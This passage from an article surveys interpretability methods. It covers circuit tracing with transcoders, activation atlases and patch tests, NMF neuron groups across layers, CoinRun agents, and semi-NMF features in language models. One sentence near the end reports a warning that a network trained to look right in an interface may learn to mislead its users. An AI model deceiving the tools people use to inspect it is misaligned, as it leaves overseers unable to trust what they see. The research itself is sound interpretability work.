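Researchers now do much of this work on language models, and they deal with nonlinearity by removing it from the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a replacement model in which transcoders stand in for some of the original network's layers. A transcoder is a component trained to imitate a layer using features of which only a few are active at once. For a given prompt, the program also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and the factors that rescale activations. The connection between any two active features is then linear, and the attribution from one to the other is

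*A* = *z* (*r* · *Jw*)

where *z* is the activation of the earlier feature, *w* the direction in which it writes its output, *J* the frozen network's linear map between the two places, and *r* the direction that the later feature reads. When a feature writes to several layers, the program adds up one such term for each. This is still an activation multiplied by a rate. The difference is that the rate is now constant, so path dependence disappears inside the frozen model.

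The frozen model holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't be used to explain why they arose, and Barez and colleagues note that the transcoders only approximate the layers they replace. The resulting attribution graphs, with features as nodes and attributions as links, also need pruning before a person can read them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

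Researchers have since applied the method to images again. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a version of it on image-recognition networks and makes the same kind of approximation, holding fixed which features are active for the image and treating the rescaling as linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to models that take both images and text.

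Researchers can also check these graphs by changing features and seeing how the output changes. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets them set a feature to any value. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports such a test on image generators, comparing features chosen from an attribution graph with features chosen because they were active together. On one generator, changing the features from the graph corrected a colour bias more often and destroyed the object in the picture less often, though it still destroyed a third of the objects. This is direct evidence that attribution can add information to a list of active features, but also that it can miss side effects.

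### Activation atlases and the patch test

An earlier intervention came out of the activation atlases of Carter and colleagues, whose tiles show averaged activation vectors. They computed the attribution of each vector that went into an atlas to every class, using the formula above and the relaxed max-pooling gradient. They then averaged these attributions within each tile and labelled the tile with the class it supported most.

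Averaging matters because the same activation vector can have different effects in different photographs. An atlas label gives the typical effect, but vectors in early layers hardly have one, because a texture means little without its surroundings. The average attributions there are tiny and the labels fairly arbitrary. At mixed4d the labels are more informative. The tiles that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water, and those with windows support "streetcar" even more strongly.

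Carter and colleagues then compared pairs of similar classes by arranging tiles according to the difference in attribution. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", one tile on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Apparently the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", a tile on the shark side resembled a baseball, probably because red stitching on white leather looks like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

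Anyone can test the predictions that follow from these readings. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". To see how general these effects were, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class for about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the real patches weren't working merely by covering the original object.

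The test is good evidence that atlases can lead people to true and surprising facts about a network. Few people would expect adding a baseball to make the network mistake a whale for a shark, and the prediction concerned the network's behaviour on altered photographs rather than another picture of its insides. The test gives less support to individual attributions. The atlas averages over many photographs, so its success doesn't show that the colour of one tile in one activation grid is correct.

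Carter and colleagues selected the examples, so the figure of 2 in 5 also doesn't measure how often a reader's interpretation of an atlas is right. They say that not every pair of classes yields such a patch, that some tiles suggest patches with little or no effect, and that they tested only one model. For instance, adding noodles to a frying pan was less effective at getting the model to label it a wok. They also note that patches optimised by a computer fool networks far more reliably. Asking people to design patches without seeing the atlas would have been a useful further control, because it would show how much of the success came from the atlas rather than from guesses based on what sharks and scuba divers look like.

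## Grouping neurons and combining the parts in one interface

Totals by position don't show which channels mattered, totals by channel don't show where they mattered, and there are too many individual neurons to inspect. Olah and colleagues therefore used matrix factorization to find groups of neurons that keep both kinds of information. They expected such groups to exist because many channels and positions are active together, while others are hardly active at all.

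### How the factorization works

The program first flattens the activation cube into a table *V* with one row per position and one column per channel, which gives 196 rows and 528 columns for mixed4d. NMF then looks for two smaller tables, *P* and *C*, that have no negative entries and minimise

‖*V* − *PC*‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their approximation. With six groups, *P* has 196 rows and 6 columns, and *C* has 6 rows and 528 columns. Together they hold 4,344 numbers, about one twenty-fourth as many as the original table.

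Each group has one column in *P* and one row in *C*. The column gives the group's weight at every position, so it maps where the group is active. The row gives the group's mixture of channels. It has the same form as an activation vector, so the program can synthesise a picture for it as it does for a tile. The reader then looks at six pictures and six maps instead of 196 tiles.

For example, suppose a layer has three positions and three channels. Group A combines the channels in the proportions (1, 2, 0), and group B in the proportions (0, 1, 3).

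| | Ear | Fur | Whisker | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Third position | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the weights reproduce the activations exactly, which rarely happens with real data. Groups can overlap, and here both groups contain fur and are active at the third position.

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) independently applied NMF to the activations of trained networks. They point out that the order of the rows doesn't affect the result. If a group's map covers one connected region, that comes from the activations, not from smoothing between neighbours.

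The user chooses the number of groups, which affects what the groups are. Collins and colleagues factorised activations from the VGG-19 network for small sets of similar photographs. For photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of her body. Two groups separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the beam. The groups corresponded to real objects to some extent. In five sets of photographs, the overlap between a single group's map and people's outlines of the main object was 41% to 65% of the total area that either covered. The method had no access to those outlines.

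### Why non-negative, and which numbers to factorise

NMF suits InceptionV1 because the network's activations are never negative. Its groups can only add to one another, whereas other methods, such as principal component analysis, allow negative entries, so their components can cancel each other out. Such a method might describe a patch of fur as a "furry ear" component minus an "ear" component, although no ear detector fired there. Collins and colleagues note that this cancellation makes individual components hard to interpret.

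The constraint makes the approximation less accurate for the same number of groups. Olah and colleagues accepted this because, in their experience, the groups seemed more independent and meaningful with the constraint than without it, though they didn't report a measurement.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also points out that a program can factorise a table of gradients or attributions instead of activations. Factorising the activations gives groups that describe what the network detected, while factorising the gradients emphasises what would change its behaviour and factorising the attributions emphasises what caused its present behaviour. Only the gradients give weight to a channel that is silent in the photograph but would change the class score if it fired. A channel that fires strongly but has no effect on the class will be prominent in the activations and absent from the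 attributions.

The article groups neurons mainly by their activations, so the groups may divide the photograph in a way that has little to do with the classification. *FACE* (2025) makes this criticism of NMF-based explanations in general and modifies the factorization so that it also preserves the classifier's predictions.

### Six groups in one photograph

The linear estimate of attribution also works for groups if the program applies it to the part of the activation cube that each group accounts for. The table shows the results for the puppy-and-kitten photograph at mixed4d, with the groups numbered from left to right by where their weights peak in it.

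| Group | "Labrador retriever" | "Tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |
| Total | 4.37 | −0.17 |

Groups 1 and 2 provide most of the support for "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat", while groups 5 and 6 do the opposite. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, so it hardly affects which scores higher. Group 3 counts against both, but more heavily against "tiger cat", so it favours "Labrador retriever" when the two are compared. A reader needs the pictures and maps to see what each group contains.

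The totals favour the Labrador, but they aren't the network's scores for the two classes, so −0.17 doesn't mean that the "tiger cat" logit is negative. They differ from the scores partly because they are linear estimates and the layers above mixed4d are nonlinear. The totals also leave out the factorization error, *V* − *PC*, which has its own attribution. NMF is designed to keep this error small, but even a small error can matter where the gradient is large. A program could calculate the attribution of the whole layer, subtract the total for the groups, and show the difference as a seventh entry.

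### Linking groups across layers

Groups computed separately for two layers may not fit together. An early layer might have one group for fur on both animals, while a later layer has a separate group for each animal. Olah and colleagues wanted the groups of earlier layers to combine naturally into the groups of later layers.

The method starts from the later layer's groups and estimates how much every neuron in the earlier layer contributes to each group. It splits each activation into one part per later group, in proportion to the absolute size of these attributions. If an activation of 6 has an attribution of 2 to one group and −1 to another, the parts are 4 and 2. With six later groups, the 256 channels of mixed3a become 1,536 columns in the table of activations. The program factorises this wider table and then merges the columns that came from the same channel.

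If fur on the puppy contributes mainly to one later group and fur on the kitten to another, their activations now lie mostly in different columns, so NMF tends to separate them. One weakness is that taking absolute values treats a neuron that suppresses a later group like one that supports it. Olah and colleagues weren't confident that their definition of compatibility was the best one, and thought later work might replace it.

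*CRAFT* (2022) links layers differently, by applying NMF to crops from many images to build a shared "concept bank" and then factorising the preceding layer for images that contain one of these concepts.

The groups in the article, by contrast, each apply to a single photograph. Six combinations of channels chosen for a puppy and a kitten would describe a fireboat badly, so the program has to compute new groups for every photograph. Group 1 in one photograph has no particular connection to group 1 in another, which makes it hard to check whether a group behaves consistently. Factorising many images together solves this problem, but the same few groups have to cover more material. Collins and colleagues could use few groups partly because the photographs in each set showed the same objects.

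### Neurons with several meanings

Grouping might also help with neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars, which Olah and colleagues call "poly-semantic". If a semantic dictionary shows such a neuron as a picture of a car, it is confusing when the photograph contains only a cat. They suggest showing several different pictures for the neuron, or describing the activations with combinations of neurons that have clearer meanings.

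Neuron groups are one way to choose such combinations. In a photograph of a kitten, the cat-and-car neuron would probably fire together with detectors for whiskers and fur, and NMF would tend to put them in the same group. The group's picture must excite all of these detectors, so it is more likely to show a cat than a car. If the photograph also contained a car, the neuron could belong to a second group with wheel detectors.

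This makes the neuron's activity in one photograph easier to interpret, but it doesn't reveal the neuron's full range of meanings. It can also create new mixtures, because with only six groups for 528 channels, NMF has to combine distinct features that occur together, such as a dog's snout and its collar. Sparse autoencoders address the problem more directly, because they learn a much larger set of features from many inputs.

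### A framework for interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents these displays as members of a larger family. An interface consists of elements, and each element displays some content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style, such as feature visualization or a heatmap. The content belongs to one or more layers, which the designer divides into units (the article calls them "atoms"). Operations can then transform the content, for example by filtering it. In these terms, the main displays look like this:

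| | Activation grid | Attribution overlay | Group view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Activations | Attributions to classes or other layers | Activations, with attributions to chosen classes |
| Style | Feature visualization | Colours over the tiles | Feature visualization and coloured maps |
| Layers | One or more hidden layers | Hidden layers and the output | One hidden layer, or several linked ones |
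| Units | Positions | Positions | Neuron groups |
| Operations | Scaling cells by magnitude | Reducing 1,000 attributions to a colour, masking other layers | Isolating one group's map |

The article also applies the framework to its interface for comparing two classes. The units are the channels of mixed4d, the style is feature visualization, and the main operation filters the channels by their attribution to the two classes. Pointing at a channel adds a second element, a heatmap of its activations. A reader might learn that a floppy-ear channel favoured "Labrador retriever", then check whether it fired on the puppy's ear rather than the background.

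A designer can change one part of this interface without changing the rest. For instance, replacing the channels with neuron groups would turn it into an illustrated version of the six-group table. The framework helps designers find such combinations, but it doesn't predict which ones will help people understand a network, and the article reports no user study.

Olah and colleagues also suggest that training examples could become another type of unit, so that a reader could ask which training photographs had most influenced the floppy-ear detectors. If the interface also included the network's parameters, people could use it to change the network, for example by giving feedback on how it reached a decision. They warn that training a network to look right in an interface may teach it to mislead the interface's users.

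### Later uses on images and games

Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) were early to reuse the method, applying it to medical imaging in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*. The network they studied distinguishes two types of white blood cell with 95% accuracy. They factorised one cell's activations into six groups and made a map and a picture for each. They also tried attribution but obtained no results worth presenting. They suggest this may be because the differences between the cell types are so abstract that a person can't tell whether an attribution makes sense.

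In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied the whole combination to a network that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels where the player has to avoid hazards and reach a coin. The network takes one small image at a time as input, chooses an action, and estimates its chance of completing the level. They studied how features in a hidden layer affected this estimate.

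They calculated attribution with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations. The contributions then add up to the change in the output. In the earlier example of a score that is the product of 2 and 3, each activation gets 3 instead of 6. They then factorised the attributions from a few thousand game images together. NMF can't handle negative attributions, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

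Beyond the first layer of this network, synthesised pictures were only "featureless clouds of color", so an activation grid made from them would have been useless. Hilton and colleagues think the network relies on small arrangements of pixels, which works within the game but gives unpredictable results on other images. They used patches from the game instead. With four groups, the patches suggested buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorization mainly selected channels that mattered.

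To test the buzzsaw group, they edited the next layer's weights so that the group's combination of channels no longer affected that layer. Across 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the group had the role its pictures suggested. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed on 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

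The groups also did not cover all of the attribution, and in unusual situations a significant share fell outside them. The interface shows this remainder as a separate "residual", which is not in the six-group table.

Factorization doesn't guarantee groups that people can understand. Two researchers rated groups from networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged 20% of the groups interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and about 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and the researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels, so Hilton and colleagues treat the result as illustrative. The result suggests that meaningful groups depend on varied training data as well as the method.

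### Neuron groups in language models

In a language model, tokens (words or parts of words) can replace positions in the table. Ecco, a software library for language models, applies NMF to neuron activations this way. But many language models have negative activations, which ordinary NMF can't represent.

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used semi-NMF to factorise activations from 200 sentences about 20 concepts into 100 to 400 groups. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in a group's mixture of neurons but not in its weights on the tokens. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, and kept only the largest 1% of entries in each mixture, or 5% for GPT-2 Small.

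To test whether a group responded to a recognisable concept, another language model described the inputs that most activated the group, then wrote new sentences with and without that concept. More than three quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the sentences with the concept. This result was comparable to that of large, publicly available sparse autoencoders, and better than that of autoencoders of the same size trained on the same 200 sentences.

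Shafran and colleagues also amplified each group while the model continued the words "I think that", and had a language model score how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The groups scored higher than the sparse autoencoders at every layer tested. They often matched or outperformed a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about the concept. The effects were modest, though, with combined scores averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 across the tested layers of Llama.

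This comparison doesn't settle which method is better in general. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that small autoencoders are hard to train on so little text, and they didn't test factorizations with 500 or more groups on these benchmarks. Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, write in their survey that large-scale comparisons remain limited and that NMF takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

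The study also gives an example of how neurons with several roles work together. Groups for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day had some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the logits of the other six days. The separation wasn't perfect, since Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6. One could identify the day the model was representing from the combination of active neurons, but not from a shared neuron alone.
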